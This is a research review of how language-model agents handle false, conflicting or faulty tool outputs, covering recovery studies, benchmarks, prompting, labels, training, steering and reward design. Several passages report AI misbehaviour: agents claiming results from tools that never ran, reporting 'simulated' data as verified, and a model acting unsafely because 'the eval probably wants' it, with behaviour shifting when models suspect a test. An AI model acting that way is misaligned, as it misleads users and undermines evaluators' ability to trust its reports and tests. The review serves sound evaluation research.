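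If a model's confidence helps indicate which source is right, a program outside the model could use it to choose between answers. Wu and colleagues tested this by having the model answer with and without the passage. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, then kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where exactly one source was right.

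That score gives half its weight to false passages, though, and a good search engine would return far fewer. When GPT-4o's own answer was right, the rule cut the rate at which it adopted false values from about 61% to 21%, but when its own answer was wrong, the rule raised the rate at which it kept that answer from about 4% to 17%. GPT-4o could answer 46.7% of the questions alone. If a fraction f of passages were false, the rule would fix roughly 0.39 × 0.467 × f of all answers and spoil roughly 0.13 × 0.533 × (1 − f). It would therefore fix more answers than it spoiled only if over a quarter of the passages were false.

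### Where tools and memory disagree

With tool calls, the model also has to use the tool properly to get a useful result. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models to answer questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. They did not falsify the tools' outputs, and they counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed.

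| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

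Conflicts were most common in mathematics, science and engineering, and much less common in the humanities and social sciences. Questions about obscure facts fell in between. Conflict rates often exceeded 70% for arithmetic and algorithms, and were around 50% to 60% for questions that required several searches and 30% to 40% for common-sense reasoning. Cheng and colleagues report an overall average of 49.8%, although the rates for the seven models average 39.9%.

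The paper attributes the mathematical conflicts to tools giving exact answers where the models' own answers are approximate. That explanation fits GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, whose answers with tools were right more often than their answers from memory when the two differed, but it doesn't fit the three smallest models. Groq-Llama-3 8B was right on about 49% of questions from memory and 12% with tools. Calculators are reliable, so the model was probably calling the tool incorrectly or misreading its results. It would make sense for a model like that to prefer its own answer.

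The researchers determined which method a model had used partly by asking it to document its tool use. Models sometimes report results from tools that never ran, so some of the answers credited to the tool may have come from the model's memory.

The study also tried to measure which source each model favors, by showing the model its two conflicting answers and asking it to choose. It defines "tool bias" as the chance that the model ends up wrong when only its answer from memory was right, and "memory bias" as the chance that it ends up wrong when only the tool's answer was right. These scores almost certainly don't measure how the models settle conflicts, so GPT-4o's nearly equal scores of 41.7% and 41.9% are not good evidence that it had no preference. The two figures add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which GPT-4o's answers did not conflict. The scores of five other models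 match in the same way, and the seventh's are off by only 0.2 points. The study is useful mainly for showing where conflicts arise.

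## Do models notice a false output and recover from it?

An agent that receives a false output early in a run may still reach the right answer by searching again, redoing a calculation or going back to the source. To measure how often agents recover, a tester can replay a run that ended in the right answer. The tester falsifies one output that the answer depends on, discards everything after it (which could reveal the true value), and lets the agent continue with tools that return true results.

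Suppose an agent must find where the director of a film was born. Its first search returns the director's name, and its second returns her birthplace. The tester changes the name in the first result and restarts the agent from that point. The agent may look up the wrong person and report that person's birthplace, or its next search may bring up the real director and give it a chance to correct itself.

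*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 study, applied this design to HotpotQA with three models and six kinds of change, producing 3,175 altered runs. Of the runs the researchers judged, 87.5% still ended in the right answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent answered correctly without saying that earlier evidence had been wrong. In about a third, it answered correctly and acknowledged the problem.

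Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%, though both models are now old. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was wrong but fluently written. If each model's range covers all six kinds of change, then the changes agents missed did barely more damage than the ones they caught, and most recoveries can't have depended on the agent noticing the change.

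Later true results probably explain much of the recovery. An agent in the matched comparison by Zhang and colleagues also came close to its clean score when only its first search went wrong.

### Why a right answer doesn't prove recovery

An agent that ends up with the right birthplace may have noticed the false name and corrected it. It may instead have found the right name in a later search and used it without noticing the conflict. Or it may have learned the director's name in training and never relied on the first search. The final answer is the same in all three cases, and in the last two the agent's output doesn't mention the conflict.

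Models sometimes ignore what a tool returns. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni gave models tool outputs that contradicted a plausible prior. Across 17 models, the median rate of ignoring the output was 12.2% for finance questions and 0.7% for cybersecurity questions. These rates suggest that ignoring the output explains only a small part of the silent recoveries. However, HotpotQA asks about well-known facts, on which models may have stronger priors.

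A tester could separate these explanations by restarting each run twice more, once with the true output and once with the false output but no further tools. If the agent still answers correctly without further tools, later evidence wasn't responsible for the correct answer. The runs with the true output would show how many of the original successes fail on a second try anyway, which could account for part of the 12.5%.

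*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses paired runs to isolate the effect of the recovery step. The researchers make the agent's view of the environment stale or missing without changing the environment. From the same point, they either let the agent continue, have it query the environment again, or ask it to reconsider its plan. Comparing the outcomes shows when a recovery step prevents a failure and when it causes one in a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

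When an agent can change records as well as answer questions, checking only whether it completed the task can miss unsupported changes. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* made lookups fail in an airline booking benchmark. Some agents completed the task but changed records without evidence for the change.

### Noticing a problem and fixing it

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether models noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking, share trading and file management, and one tool call per run went wrong. Some faults produced an error message. In quiet faults, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Another model, which didn't know whether the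 result was faulty, judged whether the tested model treated it as a problem.

| What happened to the call | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |

Agents noticed the wrong value much less often than an error message. Their 58.8% detection rate for wrong values also overstates how well they could tell wrong values from true ones, since they found fault with 26.8% of true results. *When Tools Fail* reports a similar pattern, in which performance dropped most when a corrupted output still looked valid.

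The last column is more surprising. Two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and compared with that baseline, only the loss of a tool clearly did harm. Wrong values seem to have done almost no harm, although agents missed about 41% of them. But Kraishan compares the final state of the simulated system, such as its files and bookings. If an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, the bookings stay the same and the run counts as recovered.

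This also makes it hard to tell whether noticing helps. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault, but the association weakened and was no longer significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides better evidence because it tested an intervention, in which a separate detector attached a notice to tool results that looked faulty. Task success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, though the agents still failed 230 of 320 runs. The notice could also list substitute tools, so some of the gain may have come from those suggestions.

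Kraishan also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that extended reasoning usually lowered override rates in search and code. However, the judge relied on what the agent said after the result, so it counted a fault as missed if the agent spotted it but didn't mention it. This undercounting could easily affect reasoning models more.

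Agents can also notice a problem and continue anyway, as in the runs where Yang and colleagues found the right value in the reasoning and the false one in the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same behavior with errors nobody had planted. In 68 long runs that went wrong, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before its effects showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The study looked at runs that had gone wrong, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in general.

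### When the agent can look at the source

In the replay study, the agent had to find better evidence. That evidence is much easier to find in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026). The paper's benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent small tables of sales, campaign or clinic data and asks questions such as which store had the highest revenue. The tool computes the true result, but a program alters it before the agent sees it, for example by attributing the top store's $450,000 to another store. The table doesn't change, so the agent can find the right answer by reading the rows.

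A GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67% across three agent frameworks. Tao and Yin also ran GPT, Claude and Qwen models in the same frameworks on fewer tasks and sorted the results by the kind of falsehood. They count a check only if the agent gets new, relevant evidence after the false output, such as by recomputing a figure from the rows, and not if it only says that a result "may need verification". A recovery is a right answer that follows a check or an explicit objection to the output.

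| What was false | Right answer | Checked | Recovered | Adopted with no check or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a total or average | 50% | 21% | 22% | 62% |
| Order of a ranking | 58% | 17% | 17% | 37% |
| Label on a value | 59% | 21% | 21% | 55% |
| Which group was treated | 59% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Description of the data (out of date) | 65% | 67% | 65% | 33% |
| Meaning of a column | 96% | 46% | 46% | 0% |
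| Retrieved evidence (misleading) | 69% | 44% | 35% | 22% |

The first column of figures covers all runs, and the others cover only runs in which the agent saw an altered output. Agents checked false numbers and labels only about one time in five, although the tables had at most 12 rows. They checked descriptions and retrieved evidence more often, perhaps because a user's question about the data leads them to reread the table anyway.

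When agents checked an output, they nearly always reached the right answer. But only the first suitable output in these runs was false, so any later look at the data returned correct values. The check also has to address the part that is wrong. For example, confirming that $450,000 is a plausible revenue doesn't show that the figure belongs to a different store.

Many runs reached the right answer with no sign of recovery. In one framework, 67% of all runs were right and 86% of runs included an altered output. Even if every unaltered run was right, at least 61% of the altered runs must have been right, but only 33% counted as recoveries. A human audit found that the automatic scorer missed about 13% of recoveries, which is too few to explain the difference. Some agents may have read the answer from rows they had already seen, or the alteration may not have changed the figure they used.

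Tao and Yin then made later outputs false too, each with a probability of 25% to 100%. The agent did each task twice in these tests. In 101 of 1,572 runs, it checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every check had returned false evidence. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered check, but automatic matching found the right answer in only one of them. So these tests provide very little evidence that agents see a clear correction and reject it.

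In a smaller and more direct test on 24 tasks, recovery also depended almost entirely on what the next tool call returned. Agents got false evidence in the first stage, then either true or false evidence in the second. With true evidence, agents that started over were right in 48 of 48 attempts, and those that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. With false evidence, neither group was ever right.

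Running a task again can therefore work as well as asking the model to check its answer. With one false output per task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks in a single attempt. It succeeded on all of them when it started over and gave its second answer, and on 90% when the second attempt had to verify the first answer instead. The gap between the two methods may not be real, because human reviewers scored both at 100% on a 20-task sample. Neither method would help if the source table were wrong, because every check in the benchmark relies on the same data.

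### When the agent has only the damaged output

Zheng and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the model has to finish the task using only the output it received and the rest of the conversation. ToolRobustBench changes one stage of a tool call at a time. The average success rate across seven models was 97.9% with no changes, 91.8% with altered tool names or descriptions, 77.3% with unclear or distracting requests, 68.8% with failures such as timeouts, and 45.5% with altered tool outputs. Every model did worst with altered outputs, with scores ranging from 56.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

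One kind of alteration pulls this average down. When part of the evidence was missing from the output, models succeeded only 14.2% of the time. To find out whether success was possible at all, Zheng and colleagues had a person judge 60 of these outputs:

| Severity | Answer at least partly recoverable, by human judgment | Solved by at least one of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
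| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

The researchers conclude that the models fall short of human ability, since the person judged 68% of the answers recoverable and the best model solved 28%. This comparison unfairly favors the person, who only had to judge whether an answer could be at least partly recovered, while a model had to produce the exact result. In the heavy cases, most of the answers may have been unrecoverable, and the best a model could do was say so.

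Leaving out the missing-evidence cases doesn't change the overall ranking. It raises average success with altered outputs to about 56%, still well below the 68.8% for the next-worst stage. But these scores are not comparable with the 87.5% in the replay study, where agents could look for more evidence.

### Do the written steps matter?

If agents recover without saying so, their written reasoning may do little to keep their answers tied to the evidence. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop study, *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, proposes to test this by holding the tool outputs fixed and leaving the model's reasoning intact, editing it, or removing it. It measures whether the evidence supports the final answer rather than whether the answer is right. The study's abstract gives no result, so it leaves the question open.

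Because editing the reasoning by hand has its own problems, *Thought Branches* (2025) argues for having the model regenerate its reasoning many times from a given point and comparing the range of outcomes. It found that important planning statements are hard to remove, but that removing them has large effects. It also found that a hint can gradually influence a model's reasoning without the model mentioning it, and that the influence persists after the hint is deleted. A false tool output could plausibly shape an agent's next few steps in the same way, so an agent's failure to mention the output is weak evidence that it had no effect.

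### Could the model suspect a test?

A search result that names the number 11 as chancellor of Germany is odd enough to suggest that someone planted it. A model that thinks it is being tested might check more carefully than usual, and the test would then underestimate how often the model accepts false outputs in ordinary use. The model might instead use the false value because the test seems to call for it.

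In a study cited by Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, some models said they might be in a test in 17% to 21% of simulated safety audits, where another model makes up the tool outputs. Models probably suspect a test more often than this, since they can do so without mentioning it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) lists the realism of tool outputs among the features that could reveal a test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) attributes much of the test awareness observed in its agents to the design of the tools.

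However, an agent doesn't always take an odd detail as a sign of a test. *Trilemma* (2026) sorts agents' remarks about their surroundings, separating those that treat stale data as a fault in the tool from those that blame whoever built the scenario. One agent wrote that an odd detail "might just be a scenario-writing quirk". That response would be especially awkward for a perturbation test, because the agent would have noticed the false output but dismissed it as unimportant.

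How suspicion changes behavior is much less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. The paper nevertheless finds no systematic influence on outcomes, and the episodes that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. In one such episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but poured after deciding that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

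When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, worrying behavior increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of models suspecting that they are being tested, because the more realistic audits were also longer and subtler.

There seems to be no direct evidence of how suspicion affects whether models accept false tool outputs. The closest is *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), where agents faced with a broken tool often concluded that they were in a test, and this changed what at least one of them tried next. But the researchers didn't compare that agent with one that saw the same fault and suspected nothing.

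A tester could run this comparison fairly simply by planting the same false value in a bare test prompt and in a close copy of a real deployment, then comparing how often the model adopts the value and how often it mentions a test in each. Plausible errors should give the model less reason to suspect a test than absurd ones. Errors that tools make on their own would give it even less, although the task around them can still look artificial.

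## Can prompts or training change how much a model depends on its tools?

The aim is for a model to use a tool's output when it is correct and needed, and to reject it when it is wrong. It's easy to make a model rely less on its tools, so a prompt or training method that reduces how often the model adopts false outputs hasn't succeeded if it also lowers accuracy when the outputs are true.

One training experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that the overall rate of false answers can be misleading on its own. They trained copies of Gemma 4 12B to imitate a teacher model on a mixture of true and false search results. The original model saw the false value on 359 of 418 test questions and adopted it on about 284. The copy trained mostly on false results saw it on only 91 and adopted it on about 74. False answers fell from 68% to 18% of all questions, but the copy was no better at resisting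 a false value it had seen. Its accuracy with true search results also dropped from 93.1% to 58.6%.

### Telling the model to check

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh the tool output against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. "Verify" told it to make a different follow-up call if the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report the conflict to the user and explain its choice. The table shows accuracy when tool outputs were true and adoption when they were plausible but false.

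| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

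The "verify" instruction has the best balance, since it lowered adoption of false values with every tool and barely reduced accuracy. The effect is modest, though. On search questions where the agents saw the false value both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 4.0 points.

In search, almost all of the drop in accuracy under "Compare" came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% with true results. The other five models barely changed. In the runs with false results, the false value reached Qwen3-30B only 49% of the time, down from 90%, so the model had probably started answering from memory instead of searching.

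The benefits also varied by model and problem difficulty. With the code executor, "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 points but did not lower Gemma 4 31B's. It lowered adoption more on easy problems, from 21.6% to 8.0% on additions but only from 66.6% to 58.7% on logarithms.

The search test may underestimate how much checking helps, because follow-up searches also returned altered results. When Tao and Yin falsified only one output, agents that checked it nearly always reached the right answer.

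A warning had a larger effect in an experiment from *ToolGate*. The researchers chose pictures that contained a certain object and told the model that a detector had not found it. The model's probability that the object was visible averaged 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the detector agreed with the picture. An instruction to distrust tools that contradict the image left the 0.99 average almost unchanged and raised the 0.14 average to 0.46, which was still slightly closer to the detector's wrong answer than to the right one.

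### Labeling search results as unreliable

A search provider could instead attach a warning to the results. Yang and colleagues labeled each false result with a source or a reliability rating and told the models to consider the label. The adoption rate averaged 75.4% without labels and 74.9% with the rating "high". The rating "low" lowered it to 70.3%, so the models still adopted most of the values marked as unreliable. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically significant effect on average.

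The source names made little difference, and not in the direction we'd expect. Adoption was 72.4% for results labeled Wikipedia and 71.1% for results labeled X.

Only false results had labels in this test, so we don't know how the labels affect accuracy when the tool's results are true. A "low" label on a true result might make a model reject it. A provider would also need a way to know which results deserve the label.

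### Training models to resist false outputs

Yang and colleagues also used four methods to train three models on search questions. In supervised training, the model imitates successful runs with true results. A "recovery" version of this training adds runs in which a model resisted a false result. In preference training, the model sees pairs of responses to the same false result and learns to favor the one that resists it. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for right answers, whether the search results are true or false.

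Each cell gives the change in accuracy with true results, then the change in adoption rate, both in points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Supervised, with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

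Preference training was the only method that lowered adoption of false values in all three models. Only the drop for Qwen3-30B is clearly more than chance, and that model still adopted 78.4% of the false values. Supervised training did the most harm to GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B, possibly because all the examples came from Qwen models. The training sets were tiny, with 258 runs, 327 preference pairs and 452 reinforcement questions. A small amount of standard training therefore doesn't fix the problem, but we can learn little from these results about what a large developer could achieve.

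### Steering the model's internal activity

The models may already contain information that could help them reject false tool results. Yang and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity just after the code executor returned its first result, using only runs in which the model went on to accept that result. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish true results from false ones almost perfectly in all three models. The classifier may have detected an error in the false numbers, or only a superficial difference, such as extra decimal places.

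The researchers then tried activation steering. They calculated the average difference in the model's activity between false and true outputs, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it worked on 100 new problems. For Qwen3-30B, a strength of 0.25 cut adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false outputs from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with true outputs stayed at 100%. At a strength of 1, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with true outputs fell to 10%.

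The other models gained less. At a strength of 0.25, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell from 46% to 42%, and its accuracy with true outputs fell from 100% to 99%. Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate fell from 28% to 25%, and its accuracy with true outputs also fell by one point. Its accuracy with false outputs fell from 17% to 7%, because it more often rejected the false number but gave a different wrong one.

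### What happens after the model rejects an output

Zhang and colleagues found the same limit with search. They tried two fixes on HotpotQA while making 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results misleading. The first, a prompt warning that tools may be unreliable, raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The second, a filter outside the model, ran each search twice and passed on a result only if the two versions shared enough words. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results.

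The filter blocked every misleading result. As the share of misleading results rose, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 by 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points.

To see why, compare what the agent would do in each case:

gain from rejecting an output = Pr[right answer after rejecting it] − Pr[right answer after using it]

If the output is false and the agent would have believed it, the second term is close to zero, so the gain is roughly the agent's chance of answering correctly without the output. That chance was much lower for Llama than for Qwen, judging by their scores in the no-feedback condition.

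The filter also discarded true results, which would explain how it could do harm. When only one of the two versions was true, the agent received no result. The filter accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of searches at the three levels, close to how often both versions would be true if each were misleading independently (49%, 25% and 9%).

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern within one model. When 70% of results were misleading, the filter raised Qwen's score by 27.4 points on the 73 questions the model could answer from a plain prompt without tools. On the other 227, the score fell by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. They call this directional evidence because the results didn't consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance. Still, it makes sense that a filter can only reveal an answer the model already has. For other questions, the agent needs a second source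 or should say it doesn't know.

### Does rewarding only right answers teach empty tool calls?

Some models have the opposite problem and make tool calls that contribute little to their answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding final answers, and sometimes tool calls themselves, without checking how the model used the tool.

In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the steps in better attempts more likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit:

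credit for each step = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the question

Suppose a model answers a question about a cyclist's helmet correctly in six of eight attempts, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.75, so every step in a correct attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, including an irrelevant crop of a shop window.

But each step in the two wrong attempts gets −0.75. If irrelevant crops are equally common in right and wrong attempts, the credits for those crops cancel out on average. Unlike a bonus for calling the tool, an answer-only reward therefore doesn't obviously encourage empty calls, but it doesn't discourage them either.

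The available training comparisons fit this distinction. When Hou and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their model gradually stopped calling the tool and reasoned in text instead. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one starting model with different rewards. Training with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages the model to use crops, sharply reduced the share of runs whose crops contained enough information to answer the question.

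Neither comparison shows whether the reward makes models ignore what their tools return. Hou and colleagues didn't include the accuracy-only model in their perturbation test. They compared CodeV with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which also differ from CodeV in training data and tools. Liu and colleagues compared rewards by measuring what the crops contained, not whether the answers depended on them. To settle the question, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same data, change only the reward, and then falsify the tool outputs for every copy.

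### Rewarding useful crops

CodeV's training adds a score for each tool output. For a whole run, the reward is

reward = λ_acc × answer score + λ_tool × average tool score

The two λs are weights, and the larger one applies to the answer. To score a crop, another model is given the question and the crop, but not CodeV's reasoning or code, and judges whether the crop offers useful evidence. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, a right answer with one useful crop and one useless crop would earn 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, while a right answer with two useless crops would earn 1. The useless crop in the first run gets the same credit as the useful one, because the training method spreads the run's total over all its steps.

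For tasks that don't require finding something in a picture, the tool score stays near zero unless the model misuses the tool. This keeps the model from earning rewards by making unnecessary calls.

From the same starting point, this training led to higher average scores than the accuracy-only reward on perception benchmarks (69.7 vs. 67.5) and reasoning benchmarks (54.2 vs. 51.2). On V*, accuracy was 84.8% compared with 82.7%, a difference of four questions.

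CodeV also cropped to the target more often than DeepEyes. The table shows the share of all questions that each model answered correctly with at least one relevant crop.

| Benchmark | DeepEyes | CodeV | CodeV's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 49.7% | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 24.7% | 33.5% | 76.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 6.7% | 13.3% | 71.3% |

We'd expect some of this improvement from any model trained this way, because the evaluation and the reward score each crop by almost the same criterion. On the largest pictures, where cropping should matter most, about four-fifths of CodeV's correct answers still came without a relevant crop.

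Liu and colleagues use a stricter reward. Their judge receives only the crops and must answer the question from them. The run earns a bonus if the judge gets it right:

bonus = 0.5 × sufficiency × (average crop size / this run's crop size)

Sufficiency is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 if not. Crop size is the total image data the crops add, and the average is taken over all attempts at the question. An attempt that uses half the average earns a bonus of 1, and one that uses twice the average earns 0.25. Without this part of the reward, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the whole picture.

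Human reviewers found the crops sufficient in 71.7% of the trained model's runs on V*, compared with 56.5% for DeepEyes and 43.7% for Pixel-Reasoner. In runs that used crops, the trained model's accuracy was 91.1% on V*, the highest of the three models, but 72.4% on HR-Bench 4K, about four points below the other two.

### Does a relevant crop make the answer depend on it?

Neither reward guarantees that the answer depends on the crop. A model can earn the full reward by producing a good crop and then answering from the original picture. Altered crops affect CodeV much more than DeepEyes, but more than 90% of CodeV's answers stay the same.

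When Liu and colleagues gave their trained model misplaced crops, its accuracy on V* fell by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner and 1.1 for DeepEyes. The 3.7-point drop is statistically significant but amounts to seven questions. On HR-Bench, the drops were 0.6 points on the 4K version and 1.7 on the 8K version, neither of which is significant.

Planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning lowered its V* accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. Its answers depended slightly more on the crops than Pixel-Reasoner's did, and much more on the text. Some of the crops' influence may pass through the text, since the model writes down what it sees, but this experiment can't measure that because it holds the text fixed.

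Developers could reward dependence by training a model to change its answer whenever the tool's output changes, but that would probably make it adopt more false outputs. To avoid this, training would have to include questions the model can't answer without the tool and false outputs it has some way to detect, and reward the right answer in both cases.

### Blocking calls before they run

ToolGate instead tries to keep unhelpful outputs from reaching the model. The researchers had a Qwen3-VL-30B agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to image tools. The output turned a wrong choice into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right choice into a wrong one in 9.9%. Some of the harm probably came from faulty outputs, like those that overturned a correct visual judgment in 43 of the 309 cases described earlier.

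ToolGate is a small classifier that reads the question, the reasoning so far and the proposed call, but not the picture. If it predicts the call won't help, the agent receives a message that the call was skipped.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| With ToolGate, trained on other benchmarks | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| With ToolGate, trained on the same benchmarks | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
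| Told to use tools sparingly | 69.8% | 2.40 | 99% |
| Asked to judge whether each call is worthwhile | 60.0% | 5.88 | 126% |

The researchers acknowledge that ToolGate's main benefit is fewer tool calls. Much of that reduction comes from learning which tools rarely help, since a version given only the tool's name reached 72.1% accuracy with 1.34 calls. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, ToolGate cut calls from 1.34 to 0.20 per question and left average accuracy almost unchanged, which means that agent hardly needed its tools on these benchmarks.

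ToolGate decides before the tool runs, so it can't check whether an output is true. It reduces the model's exposure to bad outputs but doesn't make the model better at resisting those that get through.

### Handing over the last computation

When a fixed rule determines the answer, a tool can make a model follow evidence that it would otherwise bypass. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write an intermediate structure before answering. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false and adding up the points. The researchers changed some of the marks and checked whether the grade changed to match.

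After the structure was edited, the answer often didn't match it. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the original structure was about 18 to 23 points higher than the share in which it matched both the original and the edited one. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on a task where the model traces a short program step by step. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could still see the program and its input, so it could work out the original result and ignore the edited trace.

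Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. That's a problem for a teacher or doctor who expects to fix a model's conclusion by correcting its checklist.

Most of these failures disappeared when the models passed the structure to a tool that applied the rule. Preference training also helped substantially, but stronger instructions helped only a little. Part of the tool's benefit may be correct arithmetic, since a model can accept an edited checklist and still add up the points wrongly. The tool also calculates only from what it receives, so the model has one less way to ignore the evidence. The model still has to copy the edited marks accurately and report the result.

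Somov and colleagues edited the tool's inputs, not its outputs, so their result doesn't show that the models would reject a wrong total. A model that always reports the tool's result would pass the checklist test perfectly, but its adoption rate would be 100% if the tool were broken.
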